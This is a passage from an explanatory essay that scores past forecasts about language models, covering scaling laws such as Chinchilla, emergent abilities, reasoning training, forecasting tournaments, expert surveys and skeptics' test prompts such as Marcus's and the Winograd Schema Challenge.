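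The other objection concerned the percentile. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez pointed out that the figure seemed to compare GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it once. He estimated that, compared with July candidates, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile overall and near the 48th on the essays. Both corrections make GPT-4 less impressive as a lawyer, but they weaken the evidence for its breadth much less, since no plausible amount of leakage explains how a model can pass exams in biology, law and economics and also answer questions its users have just made up.

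### Reasoning training

Since the end of 2023, the strongest evidence that later training stages matter has come from mathematics and programming. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clear experiment in its paper on DeepSeek-R1. The company applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, using problems whose answers a program can check and rewarding correct answers and the use of a required format. It used no example solutions written by people. The share of problems the model solved on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary school students, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. During training, the model's written reasoning grew much longer, and the model began to go back and check its own steps.

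Post-training did far more here than it had for GPT-4's exams. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model reliably produce solutions that it could already produce occasionally, rather than teaching it to reason. The study gave pretrained models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem, up to 1,024 in some tests. The reinforcement-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models solved more of the problems when given hundreds.

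Some correct AIME answers may be lucky guesses. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the successful solutions, and they saw a similar pattern in programming, where guessing helps little. Their result still depends on particular models and amounts of training, and longer reinforcement learning might add abilities that theirs did not. An ability that appears once in 500 attempts is also of little use to a user.

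In his 2020 essay, Branwen borrowed LeCun's image of learning as a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake itself, learning from labelled examples is the frosting and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. DeepSeek's costs roughly fit this picture. It put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, about a twentieth of what it had reported for the final pretraining run of the underlying model. But reinforcement learning's share has been growing. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Companies seldom publish before-and-after comparisons for their leading models, so outsiders cannot put a percentage on what each stage contributes now. Public experiments support a rough division in which knowledge, languages and most of the breadth come from pretraining, while dependable multi-step reasoning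 comes largely from later training.

### Scoring the optimists

By the end of 2023, the forecast that language models would handle a broad range of tasks had proved correct. Among eight models that differed only in size, the larger ones did better at translation, trivia, reading and arithmetic, though no one had trained them for any of these tasks. The choice of training data accounts for some of this breadth, and for much of language models' ability with code.

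The forecast that language models would perform tasks without being trained on them was partly borne out. GPT-3 could do many new tasks from a few examples, and larger versions did them better. Doing them from a plain request took instruction training, and a new instruction is not entirely unfamiliar to a model that has trained on thousands of others. But FLAN's instruction training also improved its performance on types of task held out of that training, so the model did more than memorise the tasks it practised.

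Benchmark scores cannot establish whether these models grasp meaning. Branwen's condition was that a model predict every string as well as a person does. No developer has shown that any model does this, so this part of the forecast cannot be tested as stated.

The optimists were right that one system would do the work of many if we count pretraining runs, since InstructGPT was built from GPT-3 and building on a pretrained model in this way became standard. If we count sets of weights, they were only partly right in 2021, when OpenAI offered separate models for code and text. By the end of 2023, GPT-4 handled both.

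Two claims that were usually made together have fared differently since then. Reasoning training has weakened the claim that predicting text is enough, at least for anything a user needs to work the first time. Branwen's version of the scaling hypothesis was that simple learning algorithms become more intelligent with more computation and more varied experience. It did not require that experience to be text prediction, and DeepSeek's result fits it rather well.

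## How well numerical forecasts and expert surveys did

Most of the optimists gave no numbers or dates. A few developers, forecasters and survey respondents did, and their accuracy depended on what they were predicting. Developers could estimate a model's loss accurately before training it. In 2021, forecasts of scores on difficult tests were far too low. On other quantities, such as computing power and numbers of research papers, forecasters often guessed too high.

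### Forecasting the loss

Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws told developers roughly how far the loss would fall with a larger model, but their advice on how to spend a fixed budget was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, corrected it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with different combinations of size and training text and fitted this formula to the results:

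L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of the entropy of the text, and the other two terms are the added loss from limited model size and limited training text.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can double the text only by halving the model. DeepMind had trained an earlier model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a penalty of 0.05 for its size and 0.25 for its text, so it was far too big for the amount of text used to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same computation to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16. The predicted loss falls only from 1.99 to 1.94, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice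 test of knowledge in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. It also beat models with up to 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times as much computation make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2-fold. They attributed the difference mainly to how the earlier experiments had adjusted the learning rate (the size of each change to the parameters) during training, though later researchers found other causes. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann and colleagues' data and got noticeably different constants, but much the same advice about balancing size and text.

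The loss remained predictable after this correction, but forecasts tied to parameter counts held up less well. Branwen's forecast for WinoGrande, for instance, used parameter count as a measure of progress. After Chinchilla, a 10-trillion-parameter model could be far better or worse than the one he had in mind, depending on how much text it was trained on.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* contains the most impressive loss forecast. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + k, where C is the computation used in training and a, b and k are constants, to small models trained in the same way. None had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The curve predicted GPT-4's loss almost exactly on a body of OpenAI's own code that the model had not seen in training. Outsiders cannot check the fit, because OpenAI chose what to publish and gave the computation only relative to GPT-4's.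 If the report is accurate, the forecast held over a very long extrapolation.

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also forecast how well it would do on a set of Python problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI could not forecast every ability this way. In one test, a model has to judge whether someone who won a bet with terrible odds was right to take it. Larger models had done worse on this than smaller ones, because they judged the bet by its result. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

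### Abilities that appear suddenly

Jason Wei and his colleagues collected similar surprises in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. One of their examples is judging whether two sentences use a word in the same sense, a test on which GPT-3 did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues had suspected that this was because GPT-3 reads only from left to right. Google's PaLM, which had the same kind of design and 540 billion parameters, did clearly better than chance. Scale was enough, though no trend in the smaller models had indicated it.

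Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps usually come from how researchers score the answers. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two measures, both of which give an answer full marks or none.

Suppose a model has to work out a sum with a five-digit answer, and its loss on each digit halves with every tenfold increase in computation. Its probability of getting a digit right is e^(−loss), and its probability of getting all five right is the fifth power of that.

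| Computation | Loss per digit | Average digits right, out of 5 | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 4.8 | 78% |

Accuracy on individual digits improves from the start, while the share of entirely correct answers stays near zero for two rows and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 sums, the smallest model would almost certainly get none right, and a researcher who counted only exact answers would conclude that it could not add at all.

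When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models of different sizes partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in arithmetic became gradual improvements. When they asked more questions, they found that the smaller models did better than chance. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

Their explanation is convincing for many of the jumps, but it helps forecasters less than it seems to. A sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong, and users care about whether the whole answer is right, which is the last column of the table. To predict that column, a forecaster needs a measure that improves smoothly and a rule for converting it into the final score. Both are easy to find for arithmetic, but nobody had them for essays or legal arguments. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the probability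 models give to the right answer often rises steadily before their scores jump, but wrote that this did not let them predict when the jump would come.

Later work points to the same limit. Du and colleagues (2024) claimed that abilities can be predicted from the loss, but only once the loss has fallen below a certain threshold. Gadre and colleagues (2024) found that averages over dozens of tests follow clearer trends than single tests do. In 2023, nobody could reliably forecast a particular ability, even with a correct forecast of the loss.

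### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of how well AI would do on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. Professional forecasters competed on the platform Hypermind for $5,000 in prizes per question. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH has problems from American high school mathematics contests, and the model has to write out an answer. The best model scored about 7% when the test came out, while a handful of computer science students scored between 40% and 90%. On MMLU, the best model was GPT-3, which scored 44%, compared with 25% for guessing.

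Each forecast was a spread of probabilities over all possible scores. The actual result's percentile is the share of probability that the forecaster had placed on lower results. If a result falls at the 41st percentile, the forecaster gave a 41% chance to a lower result and 59% to one at least as high. A percentile near 50 does not necessarily mean the forecast was good, because a forecaster who thought almost anything possible would often get one too. Over many questions, a good forecaster's results should spread evenly, with about one in ten below the 10th percentile and one in ten above the 90th. One or two results are weak evidence of a forecaster's skill unless they fall at the extremes.

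The first results, for June 2022, were 50.3% on MATH and about 68% on MMLU. The median forecasts had been 12.7% and 57.1%, and both scores were in the far upper tail of the forecasts. Ajeya Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that the forecasters had considered any score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Their median MATH forecast for 2025 was 52%, which had seemed surprisingly high to Steinhardt, but the 2022 score was already within two points of that.

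These forecasts were clearly wrong, but two features of the contest make them look worse than they were. Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU. On MATH, Google announced its score of 50.3% on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the record would have been below 10% and the median forecast would have looked too high. The closing date doesn't affect the 2025 forecast, since models reached that score three years early.

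Google's result on MATH shows why extrapolation failed. The paper that introduced MATH had found that scores rose very slowly with model size, and said that progress would need better methods if the trend continued. This was largely right. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz et al., 2022) reports that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of the problems. Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, solved 33.6%. Letting Minerva attempt each problem many times and taking its most common answer raised this to 50.3%. A forecaster therefore had to predict how soon someone would combine a very large model with the right training text and a better way of using the model. On MMLU, by contrast, the record came from Chinchilla, which had a better balance between model size and amount of training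 text.

Steinhardt thought that his colleagues would have done even worse than the forecasters. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasoning. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH (69.6%) and the 66th for MMLU (86.4%, by GPT-4). The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already have scored 74.2%.

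His reasoning held up fairly well too. He had correctly attributed most of the expected gain on MMLU to larger models and listed most of the improvements that raised the score on MATH. But he forgot that developers would train larger models on more text, which was the main lesson of Chinchilla.

In the same year the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They debated and revised their forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages, and the last result is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

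| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these figures are the chance of a result at least that good, the MATH score fell at about the 91st percentile for the superforecasters and the 79th for the experts. The experts' figures would not look bad for one question, but all four results were on the high side of both groups' forecasts. The superforecasters' early forecasts for MATH put only a 5% chance on scores above 55%, because they had missed Minerva. They had to correct this large mistake before the tournament ended.

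Knowledge of the field seems to have helped with forecasts about AI, but not with forecasts in general. Across all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual members of both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Such rules do well on slow-moving quantities, which many of the questions concerned, but assuming no change would have given a very inaccurate forecast for MATH.

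Both groups also underestimated training costs. According to Cotra, they expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Forecasters who expect budgets to stay flat for most of a decade will underestimate abilities even if their scaling laws are accurate.

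### What AI researchers expected

Few researchers publish forecasts, so the best record of what they expected comes from surveys led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. In 2016 she and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists 32 tasks and the year by which the typical respondent thought AI had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. Three of the tasks are closely related to language models.

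| Task | Median year, 2016 survey | When a system arguably did it |
|---|---|---|
| Translate most kinds of text as well as an untrained person fluent in both languages | 2024 | Chinese–English news in 2018, most text in major languages by about 2023 |
| Write clear Python code for a simple algorithm, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | 2021, with Codex |
| Write a high school history essay that would get high grades | 2026 | November 2022, with ChatGPT |

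The dates in the last column are matters of judgement. Microsoft claimed in 2018 that its translations of Chinese news were as good as human ones, but other researchers found that readers preferred the human versions when they saw whole documents. Sorting algorithms are common in public code, so Codex may have needed little skill to write one. Teachers differed on whether ChatGPT's essays deserved high grades.

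Even so, the forecast for translation was close, and the ones for code and essays were three or four years too late. That is respectable for forecasts made six years ahead, before any GPT model existed. The results also fit the pattern Cotra reports from the 2016 survey, in which language and programming advanced faster than expected, and robots and game-playing more slowly. An event that happens three years before the median date does not refute the forecast, because each respondent gave it an even chance of happening earlier.

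The next survey did worse, even though far better evidence was available. Grace and her colleagues questioned another 738 researchers in mid-2022, after GPT-3, Codex and PaLM had come out. Respondents still thought AI was years away from writing the history essay or answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert with a search engine. In Cotra's judgement, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. Many researchers probably hadn't tried the best existing models, or hadn't thought about what instruction training would change.

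The largest survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that most of the task forecasts had moved earlier. The year by which respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The forecast barely changed from 2016 to 2022, a period that included the release of GPT-3, but moved 13 years earlier in the following year, after the release of ChatGPT. This suggests that respondents were reacting more to products they had used than to published results.

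The long-range answers also deserve little weight because they were inconsistent. Some respondents in 2023 were asked when all occupations, rather than all tasks, would be automated, and their median date was 2116, 69 years later than the median for all tasks. The two answers should be similar, since an occupation consists of tasks. Questions about nearer and more concrete tasks are a better test. In 2023 respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would be able to download and fine-tune a language model on its own. AI could probably do this by the end of 2025, because it had by then passed the human baseline on a benchmark of machine learning work that included fine-tuning a small GPT model.

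In mid-2022, another survey asked researchers in natural language processing about the disputes between the optimists and the skeptics. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), by Julian Michael and colleagues, reported that only 17% of the 480 respondents agreed that scaling up existing methods with the resources available this century would be enough to solve every important practical problem in the field. On average, respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree.

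About half of respondents thought that models would need explicit linguistic structure to solve important problems, more than they had expected. The field contained many more skeptics about scale than its members believed, so conferences and social media were a poor guide to expert opinion in 2022. The few enthusiasts may have seemed more numerous because they worked at companies whose results attracted attention.

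Respondents split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", with 51% agreeing that it could. Two-thirds agreed that models also trained on other sources, such as images, could. These answers cannot be scored as forecasts because the question does not specify what would count as understanding. The 17% figure is easier to compare with what happened. By the end of 2023, scaled-up models did much of what the field had been working on, but the leading ones had also been trained to follow instructions, and the statement concerns the whole century, so it cannot be settled yet.

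### When forecasters expected too much

Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and in the surveys of 2022, but other evidence suggests that people do not always underestimate AI. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the 69 that had a clear answer by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were not biased in either direction. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks, overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers, and slightly tended to overestimate economic measures.

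Metaculus's numerical forecasts about AI were only modestly informative. Prieto used a score that is zero for a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the whole range, and that rises by one point each time the probability given to the true answer doubles. The average was 0.70, so the crowd gave the true answer about 1.6 times as much probability as an even spread would have, compared with 4.5 times on the site's other numerical questions. A Metaculus employee objected that many AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known, which makes the comparison harsh.

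The overestimates are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Some questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others counted papers over six months, a number that depends on conference deadlines, and a shortage of graphics cards distorted the forecasts about their price. Prieto thought the underestimate on benchmarks was about 80% likely to be real. That underestimate is also the tournament's most important finding for language models.

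Branwen's two-year forecasts from 2022 also mix hits and misses. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure his calibration. The period ended in mid-2024, an outside evaluator graded the forecasts that October, and Branwen has since added his own verdicts to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. Besides his forecasts about video and parameter counts, he expected neural networks to start generating music, which they did, and to take over the analysis of tables of data, a forecast he now calls "largely true". He thought mathematics might produce a surprise, and DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024.

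Branwen could see what the technology would soon do, but he did much worse on organisations, and his guesses about who would use the technology, and how boldly, were not much better than anyone else's. Besides his mistake about public access to models, he thought China was probably overrated, a judgement that looked poor within a year of the deadline because of DeepSeek. He also predicted no major progress in self-driving cars because their makers were too cautious, but by May 2024 Waymo was selling more than 50,000 driverless rides a week.

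By 2025, forecasters who followed the field closely had stopped making the mistake that forecasters made over MATH. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, checked the predictions that 421 people made in a survey at the start of that year. The starting scores below include the results of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
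|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
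| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and too high on software repair. Respondents underestimated computer security by 20 points and revenue by nearly half, even though they were an unusual group, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch suggests that some assumed companies would avoid publishing high scores in computer security. The revenue question supplied a figure that was already months old, but Epoch estimates that a newer one would not have closed the gap. Cotra, who came third among the 421 respondents, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had also been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

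The clearest overestimate was also the most dramatic forecast, the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, in which AI systems automate AI research within two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the estimate to about 75% after more data had come in by July 2026. Most of the researchers surveyed in 2022 would still have found 75% of that pace absurdly fast.

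Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only a little. Todd's rule of thumb was that whatever they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18. Todd wrote in March 2025 that general AI by 2030 was a real possibility, but then underestimated the pace, as the experts did.

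Expert panels chosen for standing rather than enthusiasm still seem to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey that asked how AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

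A reader pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in total. Each problem is worth nearly seven points, so a run of lucky attempts could raise the score by as much as the experts expected in a year. But the experts had allowed five years for a gain as large as GPT-5.2's, and the first model to achieve it arrived within weeks.

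## How later models did on the skeptics' own tests

When forecasters gave numbers, their error can be measured. The skeptics mostly gave examples, such as a sum that a model would get wrong or a story it would finish absurdly. These examples are the easiest part of their case to score, because anyone can try them on a newer model. A right answer doesn't always mean the newer model is better, since it may come from chance or from a web page in the training data that discussed the example.

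### A sum and a bear

Bender and Koller claimed that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals", and as evidence they printed five unselected continuations from GPT-2. Four contained a number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into a story.

Five random continuations are weak evidence even about GPT-2. Suppose the model gave "eight" a probability of 20%, more than it gave any other number. All five continuations would still miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

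The GPT-3 paper came out about six weeks before Bender and Koller presented theirs. Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random examples of each kind of arithmetic problem, worded like "What is 48 plus 76?", and put solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 got every sum of two numbers below 100 right, along with about 80% of three-digit sums, roughly 25% of four-digit sums and 9% of five-digit sums. A search of the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. Many of its mistakes came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was following a procedure unreliably.

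GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, so it was a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense, and it refutes their forecast about arithmetic. A defender could object that the many worked sums on the web supply more than form, as unit tests do for Java. But that would also disqualify GPT-2, which was trained on the same kind of text. The claim about pure language models would then apply to nothing anyone had built, and GPT-2's failure would not be evidence for it.

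Longer calculations stayed hard for years. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. The computer scientist Yuntian Deng later found that OpenAI's reasoning models could handle longer multiplications, with o1 managing numbers of up to about nine digits in 2024 and o3-mini up to about 13 in early 2025.

The other prompt came from the octopus story. Bender and Koller had GPT-2 complete a scene in which Robinson, chased by a bear and holding only some sticks, asks a survivalist for help. One answer was to punch the bear and run to the store. Another was to hold the sticks over his head until he felt no fear. Bender and Koller thought GPT-2 had learned which words go with bears and sticks, but not what any of them meant.

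Branwen, who tried skeptics' prompts on GPT-3 in 2020, judged that it could already handle Bender and Koller's bear prompt. But he was an enthusiast who chose the samples himself, and Bender and Koller never said what a good answer would be. There may not be a single one, since the US National Park Service advises people to fight back against a black bear but to play dead if a grizzly attacks. The web is also full of such advice, so a model could give a sensible reply by repeating it. The prompt therefore does not work as a test as stated, although GPT-2's answers were plainly terrible.

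### Marcus's lists of failures

Marcus published his first list of tests in January 2020, in an essay on GPT-2. He wrote the start of a sentence and let the model finish it. When the prompt described two trophies on a table and then another being added, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When the prompt described someone who grew up on Mykonos, GPT-2 completed it by saying the person spoke fluent Creole. Marcus thought GPT-2 was a fair test of the idea that a system can learn language and reasoning from data with no built-in knowledge, and he thought the idea had failed.

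Months later, a contributor to *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, an online discussion from 2020, put several of the same questions to GPT-3. The prompt set up a conversation in which Stephen Hawking answered questions clearly and correctly. GPT-3 gave the right answers about what an anvil does to a foot and what drinking hydrochloric acid does to a person. Asked how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each, it said eight, then wrote the questioner's next line, which corrected the answer to three. The contributor concluded that GPT-3 knows more than its answers show. Another participant got an excellent answer to a small logic puzzle, but got nonsense on several more tries.

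That August, Marcus and Davis published a second list. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. He ran most of them at two settings, one that always takes the most probable continuation and one that allows some randomness. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 results, which they counted as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

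They also wrote that these numbers were "essentially meaningless". They had dropped every prompt that AI Dungeon, a text adventure game running on a version of GPT-3, answered reasonably, and they kept no record of those prompts. If they had dropped 300, the 70 failures would be 15% of all the prompts they tried. If the game had behaved exactly like the model that Summers-Stay used, all 157 results would have been failures, so the 71 successes mostly measure how much the answers from the game and the model differed.

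Critics objected to the selection of examples, and some of the grading was odd too. In one story, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 continued it by having the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure on the grounds that nobody does that in a restaurant.

Marcus and Davis's best evidence is a set of near-identical stories in which someone absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of something into cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. With bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, the drinker ended up in hospital in GPT-3's most probable continuation, and Marcus and Davis scored each of these as a success. With grape juice, the drinker died. Because GPT-3 predicted harm with all four substances, the three successes are very weak evidence that it knew about poisons. But mentioning the cold clearly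 signals that something bad is about to happen, so a human author might well have ended the grape juice story the same way.

Marcus and Davis found that GPT-3 called the grape juice safe when a longer prompt explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and offered it two options. They argued that users can't know in advance which wording will work. This is a good argument that GPT-3 was unreliable, even if, as an optimist would say, it had the knowledge all along.

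The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Massimo Chiriatti ran three smaller tests in *GPT-3: Its Nature, Scope, Limits, and Consequences* (2020). GPT-3 managed easy arithmetic but made mistakes with longer numbers. It rambled when asked how many feet fit in a shoe, and its answers to ethical questions repeated prejudices from its training text. They concluded that GPT-3 was not designed to pass such tests, and that treating it as the beginning of general AI was "merely uninformed science fiction". A few prompts can show what one model does badly, but they are poor evidence about whether it is the beginning of general AI, because judging that requires seeing its successors.

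### Old failures, new models

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried both of Marcus's lists on OpenAI's latest version of GPT-3. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, the new model correctly answered between five and seven of the nine prompts GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one grades, and four and a half of the six that GPT-3 had failed. To get a dining table through a doorway, it suggested taking off the legs, whereas the old model had suggested sawing a door in half. Alexander also tried a similar example each time, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's wording, and saw no sign of that. He argued that critics keep finding tasks that supposedly require true intelligence, and a bigger model solves them a year or two later, but he did not claim to have shown that Marcus was wrong about intelligence.

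In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus relayed Davis's point that Alexander had tested only examples the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed anything that got worse. Testing only failures can also make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. If a model answers a kind of question correctly half the time and someone asks it the questions it got wrong again, it will get about half of them right without any change to the model.

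In the published results, two of the six GPT-3 failures came with a success at the other setting. In one case, GPT-3's solution was to saw the door in half at one setting and to take the table apart at the other. For a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, one continuation ended up discussing the Cremation Association of North America, while the other sensibly had the butt get stuck in the glass. So two of the new model's four clear successes on that list were things the 2020 model could already do.

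Another blog post, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), shows how misleading a single sampled answer can be. The economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and it answered that there was nothing to worry about. When he asked three more times, it responded first with a question about whether he had a TV, then with no, then with yes.

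In the title of his post, Alexander attributes the improvement to size, but the model he used had also been trained to follow instructions, partly on prompts from OpenAI's customers. A critic who tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's service might unknowingly have supplied training material for the next version. Alexander's similar examples make it unlikely that this explains most of the improvement, but they can't separate the effect of size from that of instruction training.

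Marcus agreed that the chance of a right answer had gone up, but saw "zero qualitative change". He thought the newer models had more data about how people use words but still had no model of the world, so he and Davis would always find ways to break them. When the two reran their full list on the 2022 model, they found fewer wild answers, some old failures fixed and some backsliding. Marcus offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4 they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected Marcus and Davis to succeed.

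GPT-4 made plenty of mistakes in 2023, and Marcus soon pointed out that it had trouble with questions like which word in a sentence comes third. But predicting that a determined critic will find failures is nearly as safe as predicting that a system will fail some sufficiently sensitive test. A better model could count as evidence against the critic's prediction only if that prediction specified a rate, such as failures per hundred new prompts.

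In 2023, someone gave GPT-4 all 15 prompts from Alexander's post and reported that it got every one right. One prompt was a story about buying Jack a top, which Marcus and Davis had taken from a 1972 thesis and described as still beyond AI. The prompts had been on the web for up to three years by then, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training. Leakage is a weaker explanation here than for exams, though, because the pages Marcus published in 2020 mostly paired the prompts with GPT's bad answers, and a model that had memorised those pages would have tended to repeat the mistakes.

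### A test meant to require understanding

Davis also helped design a much more careful test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which he proposed with Hector Levesque and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. It is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A typical item is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", followed by the question of what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" switches the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Each item has a second version that differs in one word, so grammar gives no help. The designers also required that simple statistics about which words occur together not be enough to settle the answer. They thought a machine that passed would very probably be doing what we call thinking in people.

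The best entry at a 2016 competition got 58% right. Guessing would be expected to get 45%, because some questions had more than two possible answers. GPT-2 reached about 71% in 2019, and later that year a model fine-tuned on about 40,000 similar problems passed 90%. GPT-3 scored between 88% and 90% without fine-tuning.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Vid Kocijan and colleagues, declared the test beaten. Davis, Marcus and Morgenstern were among its authors, which makes the concession unusually strong. Davis mentions in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* that he had been confident GPT-3 would do well on Winograd items. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that a stand-in task can be a very poor measure of intelligence, not that the machines understood.

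Doubting a system's understanding after it passes the test is partly moving the goalposts, because the test's designers had said what passing would mean. But their reasoning assumed that patterns in text could not solve the items. Large language models proved that assumption wrong without settling what else they had learned. Scores could not check the designers' further claim that passing would show understanding.

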